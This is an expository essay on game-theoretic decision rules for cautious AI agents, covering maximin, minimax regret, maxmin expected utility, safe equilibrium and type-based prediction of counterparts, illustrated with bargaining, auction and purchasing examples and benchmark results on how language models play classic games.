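In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, while either can catch a hare alone. The agent's security strategy is to hunt hare, which guarantees it a payoff of 2. If the counterpart hunts the stag, the agent gets 3 instead of 4 and the counterpart gets 1 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, each gets 2, half of what they could have had. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent thinks its counterpart is more likely than not to do the same, so even a rough prediction can be valuable. A reputation for caution is harmful here, because a counterpart that expects the agent to hunt hare will hunt hare too.

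In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so defection is the security strategy, and it guarantees a payoff of 1. Two defectors get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. An agent that predicted its counterpart perfectly would also defect, so this loss doesn't come from using maximin. In repeated play, defecting is no longer always best, because the other player can respond by defecting in later rounds.

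A trusted mediator can change even the one-shot game. Tennenholtz describes one that acts for any player who asks. If both players ask, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. With the payoffs above, an agent that uses the mediator gets 3 if the counterpart also uses it, 4 if the counterpart cooperates independently and 1 if the counterpart defects. As long as the mediator is reliable, a cautious agent can therefore use it and keep the guarantee of 1 that defecting provides, and it never does worse than it would by defecting.

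In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can cooperate by swerving or go straight. Swerving guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while going straight risks a crash and a payoff of 0. If both drivers swerve, they get 2 each, which is more than the 4/3 they each average in the mixed equilibrium, where they crash four times in nine.

If the counterpart knows that the agent plays maximin, its best response is to go straight, which gives it 4 and leaves the agent with 1. Publishing a security strategy is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, but in Chicken it lets any counterpart that reads it take the larger payoff. The agent could avoid this only by going straight some of the time, and then it would no longer guarantee itself 1. But an agent that cares only about its own expected payoff should go straight if it thinks its counterpart will swerve with a probability above 1/3.

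### Why maximin says little about bargaining

Bargaining resembles Chicken, but the security value is even less help in choosing a strategy. In the widget trade, where the product is worth 90 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, the buyer's security value is 0, its gain from walking away. A buying agent that might pay 95 guarantees only −5, so it isn't playing a security strategy. But insisting on a price of 45, accepting any price up to 90, and refusing to buy at all each guarantee 0. All three are security strategies, even though refusing to buy can never produce a deal.

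The rule becomes more definite once the seller has made an offer. Suppose the seller asks 80. Accepting gives the buyer 10 for certain, while refusing guarantees only 0, since the seller may leave. An agent that recalculates its security strategy at every turn therefore accepts any price below 90. A seller that knows this can ask 89 and take 49 of the 50 available. An agent that instead commits to a complete plan in advance can refuse 80 and still be playing a security strategy, because its guarantee was 0 from the start. A developer who instructs an agent to maximise its worst-case payoff needs to choose between these policies, which can lead to very different prices.

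Maximin also cannot choose among the agent's own proposals. The seller might refuse 45, 65 or 85, so each guarantees only 0. To choose, the agent needs some belief about what the seller will accept. Suppose the buyer can make one final offer and believes that the seller will accept any price above its cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80. An offer of *x* then succeeds with probability (*x* − 20)/60 and gains the buyer 90 − *x* if accepted. The best offer is 55, with an expected gain of about 20. If the buyer instead believes that the cost lies between 40 and 80, its best offer is 65. The choice among offers up to 90 depends entirely on the buyer's belief about the seller's cost, because the security value only rules out offers above 90.

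The owner can still improve the guarantee by finding an alternative. If the purchase is worth 90 to the owner and another supplier has made a firm offer of 70, walking away guarantees a gain of 20, so the agent should reject any price above 70. Spending half an hour looking for a second supplier may help more than any refinement of the worst-case calculation.

### When every agent plays safe

A developer who ships one default to thousands of users has to consider how copies of the agent will do against each other. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare two maximin players with two equilibrium players and find that the results vary with the game. In one of their models, each player divides an endowment of, say, 100 units between arms and production, and the players share total production in proportion to their arms. Equilibrium players spend 50 each on arms and get 50 each. Maximin players prepare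 for a rival that spends everything on arms. Heavy spending does badly against such a rival, so they spend only about 41 and get about 59 each. A player that best-responds to a maximin player gets slightly more, 59.4, and leaves the maximin player with 49.6.

In their model of two competing firms, maximin play can raise or lower profits, depending on the firms' capacity. Suppose the market price is 200 minus total output, each unit costs 110 to make, and each firm can produce at most 45 units. In equilibrium, each firm makes 30 units and earns 900. Maximin firms prepare for a rival producing at full capacity, so each makes 22.5 units and earns 1,012.5. Customers then pay 155 per unit instead of 140, another case in which caution on one side harms people outside the bargain. If the capacity is 75 units, maximin firms make only 7.5 units each and earn 562.5, well below the equilibrium profit.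 At a capacity of 90 or more, they produce nothing.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which both players have three actions and rank the nine outcomes without ties. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies. Among those, mutual maximin coincides with the equilibrium in 72.7%, is better for both players in 3.9%, and is worse for both in 23.4%. Where the two differ, equilibrium is therefore better about six times as often, although they emphasise that neither rule is always better. The comparison assumes that the players reach the equilibrium, which unfamiliar agents may fail to do when there are several. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples with two equilibria, players who each pick an equilibrium strategy at random average 1.75, less than the 2 that either could have guaranteed by playing maximin.

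*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on language models. It turned risks from a public catalogue of AI hazards into 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game, and tested 15 models on them. In the main results, where each model played against itself, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. Playing against itself, an agent that always chose the security action would reach that outcome every time in Chicken, but never in the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. The table compares that pattern with some of the measured rates.

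| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure security play | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% | 36% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

DeepSeek V3.2 plays almost like a maximin player, and Qwen3 8B does nearly the opposite in the last two games. But we can't tell from these rates why a model chose as it did. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is ordinary self-interest, so the stag hunt is the better test of caution. Cobben and colleagues sorted the written reasoning of four models into eight categories and found that talk of maximising payoffs was more common before bad outcomes. None of the categories was specific to reasoning about one's own guaranteed minimum. The models also chose differently when the same prisoner's dilemmas were presented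 as payoffs without a story, defecting about 91% of the time on average. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has one stable attitude to risk.

When different models played each other, and so faced unfamiliar counterparts, the rate of good outcomes was 6 percentage points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. The Chicken scenarios also support the warning about predictable caution. Cobben and colleagues gave six models additional prompts in which the players exchanged messages or signed contracts before choosing. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. Because both sides did this, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player worked much better, raising the rate of good outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points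 from a baseline of 62%.

Groups of agents can get poor results for reasons other than choosing cautious strategies to protect their payoffs. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues found that separate agents for each user often did worse than a single coordinator in four simulated settings. The causes they name include falling participation, unfinished work and user requests that never reached or influenced the agent.

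Identical agents can also do badly because they reason alike and make the same choice. In load balancing, Tennenholtz's strategy works for a whole group only if the agents randomise separately. If 300 users did this, about 100 would take the fast line and 200 the slow one, and the average payoff would still be about 3. If they all used the same random draw, they would crowd onto one line. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of nine language-model agents that had to divide their requests well to complete eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. Giving every agent in a group the same number in its prompt lowered the average to 5.12, while giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25. Agents running on Haiku all chose the same option whatever numbers they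 received.

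## Guarding against a limited set of counterparts

A security strategy prepares an agent for the worst possible counterpart, however unlikely the agent is to meet one. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought this made maximin irrational as a general rule. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight the next day. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a bad job, maximin requires staying in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the principle seriously could never cross a street. He thought an outcome should influence a decision less as it becomes less probable, whereas maximin gives the worst outcome full influence as long as it is possible.

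Harsanyi also recommended maximin strategies for unprofitable games. This is compatible with his other position because equilibrium play in those games yields no more than maximin guarantees, and he accepted that maximin is reasonable where it yields about as much expected utility as the best alternative.

A purchasing agent faces a version of the Chicago problem. Suppose an unfamiliar seller asks for 80 in advance for a widget the buyer values at 90. The buyer gains 10 if the seller delivers and loses 80 if the seller keeps the money. If the probability of fraud is *f*, the expected gain is 10 − 90*f*, which is positive whenever *f* is below 1/9. A maximin agent refuses even if *f* is one in a million, so it could never pay anyone in advance. Several methods keep worst-case reasoning but apply it to a smaller set of possibilities.

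### The belief behind a security strategy

An agent that maximizes expected payoff would also refuse to buy if it thought at least one seller in nine was a fraud. In any finite game, a security strategy is a best response to some belief of this kind, as it was for Wald's experimenter. *VISER* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why for a player that knows its own payoffs but not its counterpart's. Such a player can act as if the counterpart's payoffs were the exact negatives of its own. The minimax theorem applies to this invented zero-sum game even if the real one is general-sum. The invented opponent therefore has an optimal mixed strategy, and the agent's security strategy is a best response to it.

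That mixed strategy is the least favourable prior, the belief under which the agent's best available expected payoff is lowest. In Aumann's game, this prior gives the two columns equal probability. Each row then has an expected payoff of 3, which is the security value.

This narrows the disagreement with Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure of and maximises its expected payoff. Since the maximin player also acts as if it had a belief, the two sides disagree about which belief to hold. Harsanyi's traveller would be acting as if a crash were fairly likely, without any evidence that it is.

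The least favourable prior is an odd belief, because it depends on the agent's payoffs rather than on evidence. If the widget were worth 100 to the buyer instead of 90, refusing to buy would imply a belief that at least one seller in five is a fraud, although the sellers are the same. Holding the belief doesn't provide the guarantee either, because the agent is protected only if it plays each action with the security strategy's probabilities. In the two-by-two game from the first section, an agent that expects column 1 with probability 0.4 expects to earn 0.2 from either row, so it could reasonably play row 1 every time. A different opponent could then reduce its payoff to −1.

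Ruling out some counterparts raises the agent's guarantee only if it rules out the least favourable prior. Suppose the agent in that game is sure that its opponent plays column 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. This range includes the least favourable prior, 0.4, so the agent still cannot guarantee more than 0.2. If the range is 0.5 to 0.8 instead, always playing row 1 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5.

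### Sets of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) presents maxmin expected utility, a decision rule based on a range of probabilities. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in either urn, but they prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain these preferences. If that probability is below one half, then the probability of drawing red is above one half, and a bet on red from urn B should be the most attractive.

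In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If someone thinks urn B holds between 30 and 70 black balls, the worst-case chance of winning a bet on either colour is 30%, compared with 50% for urn A.

For the purchasing agent, this rule removes the discontinuity that Harsanyi complained about, because it weights an improbable disaster in proportion to the highest probability that the agent takes seriously. If the agent believes that the probability of fraud is at most 5%, its lowest expected gain from buying is 10 − 4.5, or 5.5, so it buys. If it can only rule out probabilities above 20%, its lowest expected gain is −8, so it refuses.

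Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person follows this rule exactly when the person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as that preferences are consistent and that a bet that is at least as good in every case is at least as good overall. Two of them distinguish the theory:

- Certainty-independence: a preference between two bets survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same certain outcome.
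- Uncertainty aversion: if two bets are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The urns show why the second condition is plausible. If a fair coin decides which colour to back in urn B, the player has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, a protection that neither bet gives alone. The preferences also determine the set of probabilities uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all bets. The set therefore describes the person's attitudes and need not match what the evidence allows.

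### Infra-Bayesianism

Maxmin expected utility concerns a single choice, but an agent that deals with a counterpart over time has to revise its views as it learns. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to combine sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory covers cases in which the true probability distribution may not be among those the agent can represent. This happens when an agent meets another as complex as itself, because it cannot store an exact model of the other in its memory. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can assign probabilities to some parts of the world and leave others, such as the counterpart's choices, completely unspecified.

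Revising such hypotheses is hard. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* reports finding no good update rule for a plain set of environments. For example, suppose an agent has two hypotheses, A and B, about a seller. If the seller cuts its price, the agent sees the cut and must choose between actions X and Y. If the seller doesn't cut its price, the agent receives 5 under both hypotheses.

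| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a price cut | 50% | 1% |
| Payoff from X after a cut | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff from Y after a cut | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the agent compares worst cases after seeing a cut. X could pay 0 and Y pays 4, so it chooses Y. This choice depends entirely on hypothesis B, even though the cut was very unlikely under B. Before the cut, the agent would have preferred a plan to choose X. That plan is worth 7.5 under A and 4.95 under B, while a plan to choose Y is worth 4.5 under A and 4.99 under B, so the worst case is 4.95 for X and 4.5 for Y.

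Kosoy and Appel's solution is for the agent to keep the information needed to compute these totals. After an observation, the agent scales each hypothesis by the observation's probability under that hypothesis. It also records the payoff expected in the cases that did not occur. In the example, it keeps 0.5 and 2.5 for A, and 0.01 and 4.95 for B, so it still chooses X. The agent then follows the plan it would have made in advance.

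The resulting guarantees are lower bounds on expected utility, so the agent does better if nothing in its environment is working against it. The guarantees hold only if the real environment fits one of the hypotheses. A hypothesis that leaves the counterpart's behaviour unspecified is more likely to be true than a precise one, but it supports a weaker guarantee.

### Uncertain payoffs

An agent may be fairly sure that its counterpart is competent but unsure of the payoffs. Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed robust games for this case in 2006. In a robust game, the players know a set that contains the true payoffs but have no probabilities over it. Each player chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff over that set, given what the others do. A combination of strategies in which everyone does this is a robust-optimisation equilibrium.

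In the previous section's example of two competing firms, the market price was 200 minus total output, each unit cost 110 to make, and each firm made 30 units in equilibrium and earned 900. Now suppose the firms know only that the 200 could be any number from 170 to 230. A lower price is always worse for a seller, so both plan for 170 and make 20 units each. If the true number is 200, each earns 1,000, so shared caution raises profits here too.

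Either firm could have earned more by changing only its own output. Against a rival that makes 20 units, a firm that knew the true number would make 35 and earn 1,225, which is 225 more than the robust strategy earns. This fits a general result in *Robust games* (Radi, 2017) that robust-optimisation equilibria are approximate Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty. The paper also applies the theory to competition between two firms. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) treats the profit that a player forgoes as the opportunity cost of uncertainty. In the example, halving the range to 185–215 cuts this cost from 225 to about 56, so even modest market research could pay for itself.

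Robust games do not protect an agent against odd behaviour, because each player still relies on the others to play their equilibrium strategies. Robust games also require a known range of payoffs. McMahan and colleagues point out that a player who knows nothing about its counterpart's payoffs cannot supply this range, and they recommend a security strategy in that case.

### Minimax regret

Caution can also mean avoiding large missed opportunities. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, the rule of choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the strategy's payoff against a counterpart's behaviour and the payoff of the best response to that behaviour.

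Suppose a purchasing agent can accept a known supplier's offer and gain 20, or bargain with a new seller. Bargaining gains 45 if the seller gives way and 10 if it holds firm.

| | New seller holds firm | New seller gives way | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the known offer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Bargain | 10 | 45 | 10 | 10 |

Under maximin, the agent accepts the known offer, because 20 is more than the 10 it could end up with by bargaining. Under minimax regret, it bargains, because it can miss out on at most 10 by bargaining but could miss out on 25 by accepting. The agent can reduce its largest expected regret to about 7 by randomising, with a 5/7 probability of bargaining. A linear programme finds these probabilities too, because minimising the largest regret is the same as playing maximin in a game whose payoffs are the negatives of the regrets.

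Minimax regret can also decide cases where maximin is silent, such as the buyer's final offer in the previous section, where the widget was worth 90 and the seller's cost was somewhere between 20 and 80. An offer of *x* may be too high by as much as *x* − 20, or it may narrowly fail and lose a gain of almost 90 − *x*. These are equal at 55, where the largest regret is 35. The buyer who considered all those costs equally likely made the same offer. (Drawing the offer at random in the best way lowers the largest expected regret to about 26.)

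A weakness of the rule is that adding an option the agent will not use can change its choice. Suppose the table gains a third action, worth 40 if the new seller holds firm and 0 if it gives way. The largest regret from accepting the known offer is still 25, but the largest regret from bargaining rises to 30, and the third action's is 45. The agent now prefers the known offer to bargaining, although neither option's payoffs have changed. A developer who uses minimax regret therefore has to choose the list of actions as carefully as the set of counterparts. Researchers also apply regret to sets of possible teammates, where a low payoff may only mean that the task was hard.

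### Ruling out irrational play

The worst case may include behaviour that no sensible counterpart would choose. Tennenholtz's *Rational Competitive Analysis* proposes that an agent minimise its largest regret against only the counterpart strategies that are not weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if the player has another that is never worse and sometimes better. The agent doesn't need to assign probabilities or assume that anyone plays an equilibrium.

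Suppose an agent in a first-price auction values the item at 80 and knows that no rival values it above 30. If rivals might bid anything, the agent minimises its largest possible regret, at about 40, by bidding about 40. But a rival cannot profit from bidding its own valuation or more, and might profit from bidding slightly less. If the agent assumes rivals avoid such unprofitable bids, it can bid 30, be certain to win, and overpay by less than 30.

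The rationality assumption can also lower Tennenholtz's recommended bid in auctions where the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. Bidding less than one's valuation is dominated there. Suppose that bids can go up to 100, the agent's valuation is 50 and is one of the two highest, and the third-highest valuation is 40. Without the assumption, the recommended bid is 100. With it, no rival bids below its valuation, so the winner pays at least 40 and the agent can miss a gain of at most 10. The recommended bid drops to 60. In second-price auctions the assumption changes nothing, because bidding one's true valuation already leaves no regret.

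The method is less useful over several rounds. Tennenholtz proves that in certain repeated two-player games, where each player's highest payoff is at least twice its second highest, the exclusion matters only in the last round. Before then, almost any move could be part of a sensible plan, because the counterpart may expect a reward for it later. So an agent that sees a strange opening price cannot conclude that the seller is irrational.

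To identify dominated strategies, the agent also has to know the counterpart's payoffs, which a security strategy doesn't require. Excluding them rules out only behaviour that is bad for the counterpart itself. If a seller profits from keeping the buyer's money, fraud is rational and stays in the set.

### Safe equilibrium

An agent can assign a limited probability to irrational behaviour instead of ruling it out. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) assumes that a counterpart is rational with probability 1 − ε and may do anything with probability ε. (The epsilon in an epsilon-safe strategy is instead an amount of payoff.) A counterpart may seem irrational only because it estimates the payoffs differently or has computed a different equilibrium.

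In the two-player version that suits a single cautious agent, a safe equilibrium has three parts:

- With probability 1 − ε, the counterpart plays a best response to the agent's strategy.
- With probability ε, it plays whatever gives the agent the lowest payoff.
- The agent plays a best response to this mixture.

If ε is 0, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If ε is 1, the agent plays a security strategy.

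Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium exists in every finite game. The proof for two players splits each player into a rational part and a hostile part and treats the four parts as separate players. This four-player game has a Nash equilibrium because it is finite, and that equilibrium gives a safe equilibrium of the original game.

In Ganzfried's version of Chicken, the agent's strategy depends on ε, the probability that the counterpart is hostile. Both drivers get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Let *t* be the total probability that the counterpart goes straight. The agent expects −*t* from swerving and 1 − 11*t* from going straight, and these are equal when *t* is 0.1. A hostile counterpart always goes straight. If ε is below 0.1, a rational counterpart can go straight just often enough to bring *t* to 0.1, and the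 agent swerves nine times in ten, as in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. If ε is above 0.1, swerving has the higher expected payoff whatever a rational counterpart does, so the agent always swerves, which is its security strategy.

The threshold depends on how much is lost in a crash. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, the same calculation would give a threshold of 1%. A very small doubt therefore changes the decision only when the possible loss is very large, as Harsanyi wanted.

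Safe equilibrium can permit more risk than its name suggests. Chicken also has equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other never does, and these are still safe equilibria when ε is small. With ε at 5%, an agent that never swerves expects 0.45 if the counterpart always swerves when rational, but it gets −10 if the counterpart goes straight. A developer still has to choose between several equilibria, and the agent can't be sure that an unfamiliar counterpart will play the same one.

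Intermediate strategies appear in larger games. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The table adds the defender's lowest expected payoff for each strategy, calculated from the game's payoffs.

| Probability that the attacker is hostile | Defender's strategy | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31% | Nash equilibrium | −3.06 |
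| 31% to 57% | Neither Nash nor maximin | −1.77 |
| Above 57% | Maximin | −0.96 |

Computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact algorithm took an average of 0.7 seconds on two-player games with 20 actions per player. On three-player games, it took about 5 seconds with four actions per player and nearly 8 minutes with five. An approximate method, in which the players repeatedly respond to one another's average past play, handled three-player games with 25 actions per player in under 2 seconds. Its average errors were between 0.06 and 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. A developer with data about a counterpart can replace the hostile part with a learned prediction, which makes the strategy less pessimistic but dependent on how accurate the prediction is.

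### Who chooses the set?

None of these methods determines which possibilities to guard against. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's existing preferences, which an AI agent doesn't have until someone designs them. Ganzfried leaves the choice of ε to the user's prior beliefs or knowledge of the field, and suggests larger values where lives are at risk. Even the rationality test in Tennenholtz's method depends on someone's estimate of the counterpart's payoffs.

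Data can replace some of this judgement. Suppose the purchasing agent's owner has records of earlier purchases from similar sellers, all of whom delivered. The agent should buy if it can rule out fraud rates of 1/9 or more. If the rate were 1/9, 26 purchases in a row without fraud would happen less than 5% of the time, so an owner who accepts that standard of evidence can let the agent buy after that many. An owner who insists on 1% would need 40 such purchases. Someone still has to choose the standard, based on how much the owner can afford to lose.

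The records also provide no evidence about sellers who differ from the earlier ones. An agent's own rule may change which counterparts it faces. For example, if many purchasing agents trust any marketplace with 26 clean sales, a dishonest seller has a reason to open an account there.

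## Predicting the counterpart, and what a wrong prediction costs

An owner who checks the records of earlier sellers before trusting a new one is predicting how the new one will behave. Some theorists think an agent should always make such a prediction. They treat a game as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, where the uncertainty is about what someone else will do.

### The case for prediction

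The underlying decision theory comes from Leonard Savage, who also suggested minimax regret. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes players who satisfy Savage's axioms. They respond optimally to their beliefs about the others' strategies and revise those beliefs by Bayes' law as they watch the others play.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored how this view of probability would change game theory. Some familiar distinctions seemed unimportant, including the one between zero-sum games and others. An agent that expects column 1 with probability *q* needs only *q* and its own payoffs to find its best row. The counterpart's payoffs matter only as evidence about *q*. The distinction between single and repeated play became more important, presumably because repeated play gives the agent evidence about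 this particular counterpart.

Kadane and Larkey rejected solution concepts such as equilibrium, even for a player who knows that the others are rational and expect that player to be rational too. Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away information. He added that game theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even when full rationality is doubtful. An agent can combine the two positions by first assuming that a stranger will play the equilibrium, then revising that prediction as evidence arrives.

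Early chess programs chose moves against a worst-case opponent that never made mistakes. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), artificial intelligence researchers turned to prediction when they recognised that real players have biases and limited time to compute, and that a program that took these limits into account could do better than minimax play.

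### Prediction from a list of types

A counterpart could behave in so many ways that an agent has little hope of learning its behaviour from scratch in a short dealing. Type-based prediction narrows the possibilities to a list. A type is a complete rule of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action after any history. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, called their version Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, because it combines Harsanyi's theory of games with private information and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead. It works as follows:

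1. The developer gives the agent a list of types and a prior probability for each. (A program can also generate the list, as in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019).)
2. After each action by the counterpart, the agent multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that the type gave to that action. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one.
3. The agent looks ahead through the possible continuations and weights each one by its current beliefs and the types' predictions.
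4. It takes the action with the highest expected total payoff.

Suppose a seller asks 80 for the widget, which is worth 90 to the buyer. The buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to be a script that never lowers its price or a bargainer that cuts the price to 65 with probability 1/2 in each round. Each round of waiting costs the buyer 2, and a cut would save it 15.

| Rounds without a cut | Probability of the script | Probability of a cut in the next round | Expected gain from waiting for it |
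|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/10 | 1.50 |

The buyer waits two rounds. If the price has not moved by then, the buyer pays 80, because waiting a third round would cost more than it is likely to save.

The central theorem of *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends earlier work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. It shows that an agent's predictions eventually become correct if the counterpart has one fixed type, the agent's list of possible types includes that type, and every type on the list starts with a positive probability. The agent may still never find out which type it faces. In one example, both possible types cooperate as long as the agent does, but after a defection one turns hostile for good with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates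 predicts everything it sees correctly but never learns how likely a defection is to make its counterpart hostile.

Because step 2 multiplies probabilities, it also permanently rules out a type if the counterpart even once takes an action to which that type gives zero probability. A counterpart that switches at random between "always A" and "always B" soon eliminates both types, leaving the agent's beliefs undefined. Adding the probabilities instead avoids this, but it can mislead the agent about a steady counterpart. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the counterpart always plays A, yet the agent ends up assigning a probability of 1/3 to a type that plays A and B equally often.

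Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the additive version, with extra weight on recent actions, at a Royal Society exhibition in 2012. Programs played 20-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 241 visitors, who could change their approach at any time. The type-based program won significantly more often than the visitors did, and more often than a program that learned action frequencies. A rough list of types can also be good enough. In a simulated food-gathering task, the type-based program was more than 200% more efficient than three learning algorithms, even though its list contained none of the other players' true types.

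### When learning and optimising conflict

It is hard to write a list that includes the counterpart's true behaviour if the counterpart is learning too. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Each player assigns some probability to each of three behaviours by the other: always showing heads, always showing tails, and tossing a fair coin every round.

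With these beliefs, a player can learn to predict any of the three behaviours. But its best response is to watch the other's first move and then always show the side that beats it. That strategy is not one of the three, so neither player has allowed for what the other will do.

Suppose both players open with heads. The matcher then plays only heads and the mismatcher only tails, so the matcher loses every round from the second onwards. It has seen heads once and then only tails, which rules out an opponent that always plays heads or always plays tails, and it concludes that its opponent is tossing a fair coin. Against a fair coin, heads is as good as tails, so the matcher has no reason to change. If it had followed the security strategy and tossed a coin itself each round, it would have broken even on average.

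A longer list does not remove the problem, because adding complicated strategies makes the best response more complicated still. Nachbar considers "neutral" lists, meaning roughly that they treat both players alike, do not depend on the payoffs, and include trivial variants of each strategy, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped. In repeated matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the couple's choice of films, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy on such a list and also find a best response within it. The published version, Nachbar (1997), describes this as each player choosing a strategy to which the other assigned zero probability.

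No prediction rule is accurate against every opponent. For any rule, there is an opponent that always takes whichever of two actions the rule gives the lower probability, so the rule's probability is off by at least 1/2 in every round.

Nachbar claims only that caution in choosing beliefs cannot guarantee that learning succeeds. Norman narrows the result further by requiring players to learn only the play that results when both sides optimise. They can ignore the other strategies on the list, some of which would be foolish for the counterpart. Beliefs that meet this requirement exist in many coordination games. Matching pennies remains a problem because an optimising opponent there has good reason to defeat the prediction. An agent can therefore put more trust in prediction when its counterpart also gains from being predictable.

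### Six plays in ten

Even a fixed opponent can be hard to predict from a few rounds. In the two-by-two game of the first section, row 1 yields 2 against column 1 and −1 against column 2, and the security value is 0.2. Suppose the opponent has played column 1 in six of the first ten rounds. If it continues at that rate, row 1 has an expected payoff of 0.8, four times the security value.

But the 95% confidence interval for the opponent's true frequency of playing column 1 runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. Below 0.4, row 1 does worse than the security strategy, and at 0.26 it loses about 0.2 per round. An opponent whose true frequency is 0.4 has about a one-in-six chance of playing column 1 at least six times in ten rounds.

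A Bayesian would play row 1 anyway. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a strategy's expected payoff against a distribution of possible opponents equals its payoff against their average. If the agent began by treating every frequency as equally likely, the average after ten rounds is 7/12, and row 1 has an expected payoff of 0.75. The agent assigns about 10% probability to frequencies below 0.4, and the average already takes them into account.

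The width of the interval matters more to someone who doubts the prior or is accountable for the worst case. If the opponent plays column 1 in 18 of 30 rounds, the same proportion as before, the lower end of the interval rises to about 0.41. An owner who accepts that standard of evidence could then let the agent play row 1, as long as the opponent's behaviour is fixed.

Small errors in a prediction change a strategy's payoff only slightly. By Ganzfried and Sun's bound, the actual payoff differs from the predicted payoff by at most the largest error in any predicted probability, times the number of the opponent's actions, times the largest payoff. In the two-by-two game, an error of 0.05 changes the payoff by at most 0.2. Serious losses come from large errors, which Ganzfried and Sun attribute to chance in small samples, a prior that does not fit the opponent, and opponents that change, whether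 to improve or to deceive.

### The price of trusting a belief

Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, ask how much an agent must risk to profit from a belief about its opponent that may be wrong. They measure how far the agent's payoff falls short of what a best response to the opponent's true strategy would earn. They call the largest shortfall when the belief is right the "missed opportunity", and the largest shortfall when the belief may be wrong by any amount the "risk".

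In matching pennies, an agent that ignores its belief about the counterpart and tosses a coin can fall 1 short of the best possible payoff, both when the belief is right (its missed opportunity) and when it is wrong (its risk). An agent that fully trusts its belief has no missed opportunity but a risk of 2. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy avoids this trade-off. If the matcher's missed opportunity is never more than 1 − λ, for some λ between 0 and 1, then its risk is at least 1 + λ.

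- The matcher believes that the opponent always shows tails, and it is right. A best response earns 1, so the matcher has to earn at least λ. If it shows heads with probability *h*, it earns 1 − 2*h*, so *h* can be at most (1 − λ)/2.
- The matcher holds the same belief, but the opponent always shows heads. A best response again earns 1. The matcher earns 2*h* − 1, which is at most −λ, so its shortfall is at least 1 + λ.

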